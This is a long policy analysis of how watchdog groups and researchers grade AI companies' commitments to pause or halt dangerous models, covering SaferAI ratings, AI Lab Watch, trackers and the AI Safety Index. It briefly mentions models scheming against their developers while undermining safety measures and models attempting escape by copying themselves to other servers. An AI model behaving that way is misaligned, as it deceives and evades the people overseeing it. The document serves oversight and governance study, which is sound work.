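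Anthropic could more than recover the loss by better justifying which risks it leaves out of its policy. The study gives it 25% on this criterion, which is worth 5% of the total, so raising that score to 75% would add 2.5 points.

A loss of 1.6 points could change the ranking only slightly. If each company lost its halt commitment while the others kept theirs, Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI, Meta behind Google DeepMind, and xAI behind NVIDIA. OpenAI would remain second because it is nine points ahead of G42. At the other end of the ranking, a perfect halt clause would bring Cohere only about level with Magic.

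The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to halt commitments. Google DeepMind ranks fifth overall but scores 10% on this criterion, while xAI is joint eighth and scores 50%. xAI's total is low largely because it scores 5% for treating risks, which covers security and safeguards. G42 ranks third mostly because it scores 38% for governance.

SaferAI gives its halt criterion more than twice the average weight, which is about 1.5% across 65 criteria, and only four others have a larger fixed weight. The criterion still has little effect on the total score because Stelling and colleagues set out to assess a company's whole system for managing risk. There is a good argument for that breadth, since a halt clause achieves little if the company never tests its models or if nobody inside it can challenge a decision to release. But it also means that a company's total score would barely change if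 it dropped its promise to stop.

### The earlier ratings

SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers and the system cards that developers publish with new models. The July 2025 ratings used only the safety policies, with 65 criteria and a scale from 0 to 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The study by Stelling and colleagues has the same design and adds the full reasoning.

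Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the narrower reading. A policy formally commits a company to keep doing something, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, which could give them an unfair advantage. And system cards vary a lot in detail, even between models from the same company.

The change makes it hard to compare the first ratings with the later ones. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. Their policies may have become weaker, but the companies may also have lost credit for work described in documents that SaferAI no longer counts. The narrower reading also means that a company's score would not change if it held back a model and explained why in a system card, even though that would be some of the best evidence that it takes its halt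 commitment seriously.

### What the scores can't measure

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this gap between what companies write and what they do, a cautious company that says little in public may score too low, and a company that makes strong promises and ignores them may score too high. Their example of an ignored promise is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its policy had promised to share its test results. They suggest that only independent audits would let outsiders distinguish the two kinds of company.

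SaferAI also says that it assesses whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good. This limit differs from that of METR's survey, because SaferAI does consider how detailed and firm a commitment is, but it can't establish whether the promised process would work. A company could score well on halting by committing unconditionally to halt at a certain threshold, even if the threshold were so high that a dangerous model wouldn't trigger it.

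The third limitation they state is subjective judgement. They note that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators could disagree about ambiguous passages. Nine of the twelve companies have one of these two scores on the halting criterion, and another team might well reverse a difference like the one between Amazon's 25% and xAI's 50%.

A low score is not necessarily a reason to rewrite the clause. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety policies can serve two purposes. A company may use its policy to develop its own methods, and then it needs room to change them as it learns. Or the policy may be meant to let regulators and the public hold the company to its commitments, and then every use of "may" is a weakness. Stelling and colleagues say their findings do not settle which purpose is right, though they mark down discretionary language in either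 case. They also describe their standard as aspirational and note that low scores may be natural in a young field.

The standard is partly SaferAI's own. Three of the study's six authors, Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also worked on the framework that the criteria come from. That framework borrows from industries with decades of experience, but deciding how a rule for nuclear plants should apply to a language model still took judgment. A company that rejects those judgments will not find the scores persuasive.

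SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, one of those it graded, and Stelling and colleagues disclose this several times. There is no sign of favouritism in the halting criterion, where G42 gets only 25% for a clause that might have earned more. The connection is more awkward in the criterion on whether independent experts have reviewed a company's account of how its models could cause harm. G42 scores 50% there, in part because its policy names METR and SaferAI as the outside organisations that helped refine its list of dangerous capabilities. That score contributes one point of G42's 24, and the company would still be third without it.

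## AI Lab Watch and the commitment trackers: listing promises and checking compliance

From 2024 to September 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored large AI developers on their safety practices. He wanted to grade what companies do, whereas SaferAI grades what they have written. He started the site alone, without funding or institutional backing. It had a scorecard and a separate page listing the companies' commitments.

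### The scorecard and its two versions

Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take to improve safety, then searched public information for signs that companies were taking them. He grouped these criteria into categories and weighted them by their current importance for safety and by how much they revealed about a company. The scores and weights are "largely judgment calls", according to AI Lab Watch, and he endorsed the site's text more than its numbers.

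The first version, launched in 2024, included categories for deployment, risk assessment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research. Some of its criteria depended on whether a company already had a particular safeguard, such as identity checks on its customers. One reader objected that companies whose models were still fairly harmless did not need such safeguards, and that a credible plan to introduce them later should be enough. Stein-Perlman agreed in principle and suggested that the criterion should also accept evidence that a company was prepared to introduce the checks at a stated level of danger, provided that level was not too high. He had not included this option because he doubted that it would change any company's score.

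The same exchange raised the opposite worry, that a company could then collect points just by saying it would act. Another critic thought the scorecard already gave too many points for voluntary promises, which companies can easily break. Anyone scoring a halt commitment has the same problem, because until a model becomes dangerous, they can score only the promise.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, announced a replacement for which he had redone the content from scratch. Internal governance was no longer a category. Planning and the prevention of scheming now were. (A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures.) These were the results in July 2025:

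| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
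| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Stein-Perlman admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a reader, asked why it then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% or 50% meant. SaferAI tries to answer that question by describing each value on its scale.

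### Where pausing counted

None of the seven category descriptions mentions pausing. The closest is planning, which covers how companies prepare for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety proves difficult. That preparation could reasonably include a plan to stop. But planning makes up only 6% of the overall score, so Google DeepMind's 26%, the best in the category, added about 1.6 points to its total of 21.

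A written halt clause seems to have earned next to nothing. OpenAI and Meta had both promised to stop development at a critical level of risk, and both scored zero for planning. Meta's other scores make it possible to work out how much its clause could have added anywhere on the scorecard. Apart from safety research, where a promise to halt would be out of place, Meta scored only 1% for risk assessment and 2% for preventing scheming:

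27% × 1% + 21% × 2% = 0.69%

Meta's clause therefore added at most about 0.7 of a point out of 100, or roughly one point if the published scores are rounded. A stricter clause might have earned more, since Stein-Perlman may have judged Meta's too weak to count.

His advice to companies also gave pausing a low priority. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, from October 2024, describes the actions he considered most important and mentions preparing for a pause only in a footnote on lesser or more speculative ones. There he recommends that a company plan what it and its staff would do if it had to pause for safety, and prepare so that a pause would be less disruptive. He lists the plan for staff under internal governance. Internal governance was also a category in the first scorecard, but by one reader's count half of its points went to whistleblower policies and to avoiding non-disparagement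 agreements, which stop former employees from criticising a company.

The main text of the advice discusses pausing after a company has caught a model scheming against its developers. Even then, a pause is only one of two acceptable responses. The company should either tell everyone and pause deployment, or go on high alert by disabling some of the riskier uses and checking suspicious outputs more closely.

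Stein-Perlman put preparation ahead of promises. He granted that a commitment not to create a very dangerous model until the company could secure its weights would be enough in principle. But protection against the most capable state attackers probably requires physical changes to data centres, which take a long time. A company that started too late would have to proceed unsafely or "pause while the less scrupulous race ahead". He therefore wanted companies to begin the security work immediately, whether or not they had promised to halt. In the 2025 scorecard, preparation for extreme security has twice the weight of planning, and no company scored above 5% for preparation.

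This is a serious argument for scoring a halt clause low. The clause matters only if the company has failed to prepare, and an unprepared company is also the one for which stopping would be most expensive. But a company may prepare diligently and still face the danger before it is ready. Outsiders would then want to know about its halt clause, and they can learn almost nothing about it from the scorecard's totals.

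In September 2025 Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site, though he said he might return or hand it over to someone else. The scorecard therefore never covered Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its pause commitment, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

### A separate list of promises

The page of company commitments dates from May 2024, a year before the new scorecard. In his announcement on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman called it the best page in the site's Resources section and said that, like the rest of that section, it was "not connected to the scorecard". He didn't explain why, but the separation suits a scorecard that mainly rewards action, because a company can make a promise without having done anything yet. It also let him record a promise without deciding how many points it deserved.

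He did think a company that has identified a good action should usually announce it as well as take it, because the announcement draws attention to the action, makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it credit and encourages competitors to do the same. He added that companies should sometimes explain their plans for various situations, but should distinguish these plans from binding commitments.

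Stein-Perlman drew this distinction between promises and intentions when Google DeepMind updated its framework. He called the new version "not very commitment-y" and quoted its statement that "we intend to evaluate" the company's most powerful models regularly. A company that doesn't follow through on a stated intention hasn't broken a promise, so an outsider checking compliance would have no violation to report.

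Stein-Perlman recommended two kinds of conditional promise. In the first, a company ties safety measures to particular warning signs, as in Karnofsky's if-then commitments. The second is for measures that would be burdensome and ineffective if only one company adopted them. The company promises to adopt such a measure once it has assurance that all the other frontier developers will too, and explains how they could provide that assurance.

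Anthropic argued in 2026 that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. A company with that concern could replace its unilateral promise to halt with an offer to pause alongside its competitors, and specify what evidence it would accept from them. Without that standard of evidence, the company could always say it had not yet received enough assurance.

In 2024 Stein-Perlman also listed useful commitments that no company had made. One was to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape. This halt commitment is unusual because an event triggers it, rather than a level of capability. Outsiders would probably agree more easily that a model had tried to copy itself to another server than that it had given "meaningfully improved assistance" to an attacker. They would still depend on the company to report the event, and they could disagree about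 whether an escape attempt counted if it happened in a test after researchers had encouraged it.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

METR's index lists the policies that companies published after the Seoul summit but does not grade them. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit led by Tyler Johnston, grades them in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which appeared in February 2025, when the deadline for publishing a policy passed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, refers to the tracker in its account of the deadline.

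The tracker grades each company on the quality of its written commitments and, where there is evidence, on how it has carried them out. Its creator asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them one opinionated view. The main finding was that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to meet every component of the promise. The press release names Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them.

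Of these three companies, Mistral had no framework, xAI had only a draft, and Meta had a framework with a halt clause. A headline that groups them together doesn't show which companies had promised to halt, so the individual ratings are more useful for that. The Midas Project did find strengths in the published policies. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic specifically addressed biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously and deceptive alignment.

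Different parts of the Seoul promise have to be checked in different ways. Each signatory had to publish a framework by a fixed date, and anyone could check on that date whether it had. The framework had to contain thresholds and explain what the company would do if it could not keep its risks below them, which a reader can check with the methods METR and SaferAI use. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds concerns future conduct. In February 2025 a tracker could check whether a company's policy included this promise, but could check whether the company had kept it only if one of its models had already crossed a threshold.

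The February 2025 findings are also a poor guide to the policies of late 2026. xAI has since replaced its draft. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the AI Safety Index said in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

### Scoring the White House commitments

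The most systematic check on whether AI companies keep their promises covers an older set of commitments. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the sixteen companies had kept them.

The researchers first divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. For instance, they split the commitment to research societal risks into four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. Scoring sixteen companies on every indicator took 480 decisions. A company scored 1 if its public documents were enough to show that it had met that part of the commitment, and 0 if the researchers found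 no such evidence.

They collected blog posts, research papers, transparency reports, safety frameworks and other documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024. They also ran automated queries on Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the documents it linked to. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, which they thought made the comparison fairer because each company controls what it publishes and therefore its own score.

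OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 52%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company may score zero here because its security is poor, or because it has good security and prefers not to describe it to potential thieves. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities but defend the method on the grounds that the companies made their promises publicly and have expressed support for transparency.

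None of the 30 indicators concerns halting. The closest is whether a company reports on the adversarial testing it used to determine whether a model was fit for deployment. A company could meet this indicator by publishing the results of a test its model failed, even if it released the model anyway. The indicators leave out halting because the researchers drew all of them from the text of the commitments, which deal with testing, sharing information, security, watermarks, reporting and research.

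The security results still matter for halt commitments because several companies promise to stop development if they cannot protect a dangerous model. To judge whether a company should stop, an outsider has to know how good its security is. Meta and NVIDIA both have a clause on halting development, according to METR, and both scored zero on the security of their weights. At the end of 2024, outsiders therefore had little basis in the two companies' public documents for judging whether their security was adequate.

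### When the trigger has not been reached

The White House commitments suit this kind of scoring because they mostly describe things a company should be doing already. A halt commitment requires nothing until its trigger is reached. Before then, a company that continues to train and release models has neither kept nor broken the promise, and its conduct doesn't show whether it is prepared to stop or intends to.

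Suppose researchers added a 31st indicator for the Seoul promise, measuring whether a company has halted when it could not contain a model's risks. Only a company that had reached a threshold and stopped could score 1. A company whose models had never come close to its threshold would score 0, the same as one that had crossed its threshold and released the model anyway. Asking instead whether the company has avoided releasing such a model doesn't help much, because every company without a known violation would score 1, including one that had never tested its models.

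The obvious remedy is a third score for "not triggered", but to award it the researchers would have to know that no model had reached the threshold, and most of the evidence comes from the company's own tests. Stein-Perlman doubted that this evidence was good enough, and in June 2025 he published a post titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". When he relaunched the scorecard, he also started a second website about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* describes the site as almost the only analysis of its kind.

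If he is right, an outsider who sees that a company has never halted can't tell whether its models are all below the threshold, one crossed it without the tests detecting this, or the company knew that one had crossed it and carried on. Only the last is clearly a broken promise, though the second might break a separate promise to test properly, if the company made one. Vague wording makes compliance even harder to judge, as in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's safeguards.

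A company can also change its promise before it reaches the trigger, as the Seoul text allows. If a company promised in 2023 to pause, removed the promise in 2026 and reached the old threshold in 2027, a tracker that compared its conduct only with its current policy would show no violation. To catch the change, analysts have to keep earlier versions of the policy and compare them, then decide whether a withdrawn promise should count against the company.

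Outsiders can check more about a company's preparations, such as whether it published its tests before releasing a model and whether it has a plan for what its staff would do during a pause. Anthropic's early promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop required preparation of this kind, because it applied from the day the company made it. Evidence of such preparations would make a halt more credible, though a company with excellent plans might still not use them if a competitor was about to overtake it.

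Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify in advance what evidence would show compliance, and that companies report on what they have done, for example six months after signing. For a halt commitment, a company could report whether each new model had reached a threshold, which tests it had relied on, and whether anyone outside the company had checked the results. A tracker could then record "not triggered" based on published evidence, and could revisit the company's dated claim if someone later showed that the model had been more dangerous than the company believed.

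## Expert grading: the AI Safety Index and the GovAI rubric

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades after reading evidence about each company's policies, tests, products and conduct. Researchers at GovAI designed a rubric for similar panels, but it covers only safety policies. Both leave a lot to the individual grader's judgement.

### How the Index produces a grade

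The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, which they group into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders |
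| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The published safety policy |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Transparency, voluntary commitments, lobbying |

Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies have published, supplemented by news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing. Five companies answered, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

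Staff then prepare grading sheets that define each indicator, explain why it matters and summarise the evidence for each company. The sheets also list related laws, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises and face more binding rules than American ones.

Seven reviewers graded the companies in Summer 2026. Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj work mainly on technical AI. Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, Robert Trager studies international governance, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well, and gives each company one letter grade per domain. Each also decides how much each indicator counts.

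The institute converts the letters to numbers (a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7 and an F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the six domains. If one of five reviewers lowers her grade for a company's safety framework from B to B- because the halt clause is weak, the domain average falls by 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06, and the overall score by 0.06 ÷ 6 = 0.01. If all five did the same, the overall score would fall by 0.05.

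### Where halting comes into the Index

None of the 37 indicators is devoted to halting, but the instructions for two of them mention it.

In the safety frameworks domain, reviewers grading "Risk Analysis & Evaluation" look for measurable thresholds that link a level of danger to a required safeguard. According to the grading sheet, a company without such thresholds cannot decide consistently "when to halt development or implement additional safeguards". Halting is thus a reason for having thresholds, but the sheet has no criterion for whether the company has promised to halt.

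The instructions for "Existential Safety Strategy" are more direct. Companies should "specify clear criteria for when they would halt development/deployment". But this is one item in a long list that also includes solving alignment, defending against state hackers and sharing the benefits of AI if it causes mass unemployment. According to the sheet, safety frameworks get only a brief mention here because reviewers evaluate them in the other domain. A halt clause in a safety framework can therefore be missed under both indicators.

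The safety frameworks domain follows the structure of SaferAI's ratings and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but the institute's own panel does the scoring. The Index condenses SaferAI's criteria into 13 rows of evidence but has no row for the halting criterion, so the relevant facts are scattered. OpenAI's promise appears as "development halts [Critical]", the last item in a list of safeguards. xAI's option of temporarily shutting down a system appears under decision-making. The entries on Meta's thresholds include a definition of a Critical level of risk but no information on whether Meta has to stop when a model reaches it.

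Mistral has no safety framework. Staff filled its column on these sheets with the Seoul commitments, noting that this was "just for reference". The Seoul line on halting is the bluntest halt commitment on the sheets, but Mistral received an F for the domain.

The grade descriptions don't mention halting either. A framework gets a B if it covers the main risks with "defined thresholds and oversight" and has only minor gaps, and a C if it lacks clear thresholds or details about governance. Read literally, the scale would allow an A for a framework with no halt clause.

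### The grades in Winter 2025 and Summer 2026

The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covered eight companies. Its main findings do not mention pausing, but they include criticism of some of the things a halt depends on. Reviewers thought that Meta's trigger for safeguards was too high, and that xAI did not specify what would follow if a model crossed a threshold.

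Pausing became a main finding in Summer 2026, when reviewers criticised four companies for retreating from their commitments. These are the companies' grades in the two editions:

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
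| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |

The AI Safety Index raised Anthropic's and Meta's grades for safety frameworks in the same edition that criticised both companies for weakening their commitments to pause. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited its provisions for outside review. They also praised Meta's analysis of how its models could cause harm. Because a single letter grade covers the whole domain, readers can't tell how much the weaker halt commitments counted against these improvements.

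Someone who read only the news coverage would learn even less. The summary of AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) begins with Anthropic's first-place ranking.

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, though its score fell by only 0.03. The published scores suggest that a C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI moved from just above that line to just below it. The Summer edition is inconsistent about the company's grade, giving a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

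Small changes in the domain grades are also hard to interpret. According to the grading sheets, OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025 and xAI in August 2025, so reviewers had the same two documents for both editions. OpenAI's grade for safety frameworks stayed at C+, while xAI's fell from D+ to D. xAI's drop may come from other evidence or from changes to the panel, which lost two of its eight members and gained one. A company's grade can therefore move by one step, the size of Anthropic's rise from C+ to B-, without any change in its policy.

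The Summer edition also criticizes the halting provisions of xAI and Meta. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, which in the reviewers' view makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Meta's framework gives its board no stated power over deployment.

In the introduction, the institute also discusses recent statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind supporting a possible pause. All of them would pause only if other leading companies did too. According to the institute, the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. These correspond to three of the six parts of a halt clause.

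AFP describes the ranking as semiannual. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth, and no later one seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### What a panel can notice, and what it conceals

The Summer finding about pausing shows the main advantage of a panel. No indicator covers whether a company has withdrawn a promise, but the reviewers knew the history and could comment on it. A researcher working through a fixed list of criteria may see that a commitment is weak without checking how it has changed.

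Outsiders can't check how the reviewers reached their grades, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages and unattributed comments. A C for a company's framework could mean that every reviewer gave it a C, or that some gave it a B and others a D. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes its reasons for every score. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators as they see fit and keeping the grades consistent.

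Staff also influence the result by how they select and describe the evidence. A reviewer who reads the existential safety sheet before grading sees the staff's opinions as well as the facts. On that sheet, staff wrote that Anthropic had continued to update its plans, "albeit with less commitment on unilateral pause", and called the company arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence.

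The institute says it has to assume that official company reports are true. Companies also rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their model weights, so the panel can't judge when a promise to halt over poor security should take effect.

The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for a pause. In March 2023 it published an open letter, signed by Russell among others, in which it asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. One of the ten indicators under information sharing is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so companies are judged partly on whether they support the institute's own campaign.

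Whatever the institute's position, anyone can check the finding about pausing by comparing the old policies with the new ones. That position matters more for the standard the companies have to meet. The panel concluded that a commitment to pause should be unilateral and should not depend on what competitors do. Karnofsky argues for escape clauses, and a panel that accepted his argument could have read the same policies and considered a conditional commitment more realistic.

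### The GovAI rubric

In 2024, when only four companies had published a safety framework, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria for judging such documents. They divided these into 21 indicators:

| Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | 3 |
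| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty and mistakes? | 4 |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | 3 |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | 4 |
| Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence? | 2 |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties check the framework and its implementation? | 2 |

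Each criterion gets a grade from A to F, including E. An A means any improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework meets the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement. An F means almost everything needs work.

Alaga and colleagues describe pausing as a normal part of a safety framework, since a developer whose model crosses a "red line" must stop and reassess. But none of their 21 indicators covers whether a framework provides for a pause, so a grader has to assess a halt clause through more general questions, such as whether the commitments are clear.

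"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" advises against combining the seven grades into one. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, but its average would look respectable. For those who still want a total, the paper suggests weighting each of the three groups of criteria (effectiveness, adherence and assurance) and multiplying the results. Multiplying does lower the total sharply when one score is very low, but the weights would not affect the ranking, because doubling one weight would double every company's total.

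### Two graders and one clause

Alaga and colleagues warn that their criteria are hard to measure objectively, so different graders may give different scores. An invented halt clause shows how this could happen:

> If our tests show that a model can shut down a power grid without human help, we will stop training it until our safety committee finds its safeguards effective. The committee reports to the chief executive. We may revise this policy as the science develops.

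The rubric also allows graders to score individual indicators, which suits a single clause better than the seven broad criteria. Suppose two experts, Ines and Paul, both read the clause carefully and grade it on six of them:

| Indicator | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pathways (how following the clause would reduce risk) | B: The model can't become more dangerous once training stops. | D: The company may still release the model it has. |
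| Revisions (whether the company keeps the policy up to date) | B: The company expects to learn and update. | E: It could remove the promise on the day a model reaches the trigger. |
| Difficulty (how hard the commitment is to meet) | A: Stopping a training run requires no new technology. | D: Stopping could cost the company its place in the market. |
| Autonomy (whether the responsible staff are independent) | C: A committee decides, not the product team. | D: The committee answers to the chief executive, who also wants to sell the model. |
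| Clarity (whether the wording is precise) | B: The trigger is a specific ability. | D: "Effective" could mean almost anything. |
| Implementation audits (whether outsiders check) | F: Nobody outside the company is involved. | F: Nobody outside the company is involved. |

If an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, Ines's grades average 3.3, between a B and a C, and Paul's average 1.5, between a D and an E, though neither misread the clause.

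Some of their disagreements arise because the indicators can be read in more than one way. Companies earn credit under the rubric for continually reviewing their frameworks, since early versions are likely to have flaws. But the freedom to revise a halt commitment also lets a company avoid halting by changing the commitment. Alaga and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that a framework should ideally specify points at which the company will update it before proceeding. The invented clause leaves the timing of updates open, so Ines and Paul can each defend their grade.

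If the company changed "will stop" to "may stop", Paul would have to raise his grade on the difficulty indicator, because the company could keep the new commitment without ever stopping. The indicator is useful because a commitment the company can't fulfil gives false reassurance. But it also means that a weaker halt clause can gain points under feasibility while losing them under credibility and clarity.

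Graders may also have different ideals. Alaga and colleagues deliberately do not use current best practice as the standard for credibility. They think an ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone has formally verified that it is safe. A grader with that ideal would give a low mark to every clause that lets training begin and stops it only after a bad test result.

### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

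Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of applying the rubric, and each would treat the disagreement between Ines and Paul differently.

In a survey, independent experts grade the frameworks separately, and the organisers average the results. Ines's and Paul's scores would average 2.4, between a C and a D, which neither of them thinks is the right grade. Alaga and colleagues therefore suggest that the organisers can also report how widely the grades varied, and why. They would prefer more than 20 participants, though they doubt that enough qualified people have the time. The AI Safety Index is essentially a survey of this kind, with seven reviewers, but it doesn't report how much their grades varied.

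A Delphi study begins with the same survey. The participants then see each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may change their grades. If Ines had not noticed that the company could still release the model, Paul's comment could persuade her to lower that grade. They would probably still disagree about difficulty, but they might discover that Ines was thinking about technology and Paul about money. The process takes more time, and participants may follow the most prominent expert instead of the best argument.

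Auditors work with confidential documents and can interview staff, so they could find out what the safety committee means by "effective", or whether the chief executive has ever overruled it. An audit would help most with the questions about autonomy and compliance, which Ines and Paul could only guess at from the text. But it requires the company's cooperation, and auditors will probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements, in which case outsiders would have to trust the grade without seeing the evidence for it.

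Alaga and colleagues published sample grades only for five hypothetical frameworks. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have since graded real ones, but both used SaferAI's criteria or a version of them instead of the GovAI rubric. It is unclear whether any other group has used the rubric.

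## Where the assessments disagree about the same clause

METR and SaferAI read the same twelve policies in 2025, and their verdicts on halting often seem to contradict each other. METR credits Google DeepMind with conditions for halting both deployment and development, but SaferAI gives the company only 10% for its policy on halting. METR has no entry for xAI on halting development, yet xAI shares SaferAI's highest score. In some of these cases the two organisations asked different questions, and in others they judged the same words differently.

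### The twelve policies in 2025

The table combines METR's two entries with Stelling and colleagues' scores on criterion 2.2.4, SaferAI's criterion on halting. It also labels each policy's provisions firm, conditional or absent, as defined at the start, and gives the main reason they are not firm.

| Company | METR: deployment | METR: development | SaferAI score | Label: deployment | Label: development | Main reason |
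|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 50% | Conditional | Conditional | Anthropic compares the models itself and may use interim measures instead |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 50% | Conditional | Conditional | Its leadership may accept the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 10% | Conditional | Conditional | It only gives examples of acceptable risk |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 50% | Conditional | Conditional | The trigger depends on what other models can do |
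| G42 | Yes | Yes | 25% | Conditional | Conditional | The trigger is a capability that "could facilitate" threats |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 25% | Conditional | Conditional | The trigger is a risk it cannot "sufficiently mitigate" |
| Naver | Yes | No | 10% | Conditional | Absent | It writes "should", not "will" |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 25% | Conditional | Absent | Amazon judges whether its safeguards are appropriate |
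| xAI | Yes | No | 50% | Conditional | Absent | It "may" shut a system down |
| Magic | No | Yes | 25% | Absent | Conditional | Magic judges whether its tests are adequate |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | 25% | Absent | Conditional | It can pause "when necessary" |
| Cohere | No | No | 0% | Absent | Absent | No provision for halting |

No company has made a firm commitment to either kind of halt. Anthropic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft write that they will or must halt development, but outsiders can't check their triggers. NVIDIA doesn't write that it will halt.

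Nothing is in the top category, so the labels only repeat METR's entries, with every Yes changed to "conditional" and every No to "absent". Anthropic's promise to pause training has the same label as NVIDIA's remark about its ability to pause, so the reasons in the last column are more informative than the labels.

### How often METR and SaferAI agree

To count agreements, we have to convert SaferAI's percentages to yes or no. A reasonable cut-off is 50%, the lowest score on SaferAI's scale for a policy with a structured approach. Stelling and colleagues list the four companies that reach it as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which matches their main table of scores. The criterion's title refers to putting development on hold, so METR's entry on development is the closest equivalent.

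| | SaferAI: 50% or more | SaferAI: less than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **METR: halts development** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Google DeepMind, G42, Microsoft, Magic, NVIDIA |
| **METR: no entry** | xAI | Amazon, Naver, Cohere |

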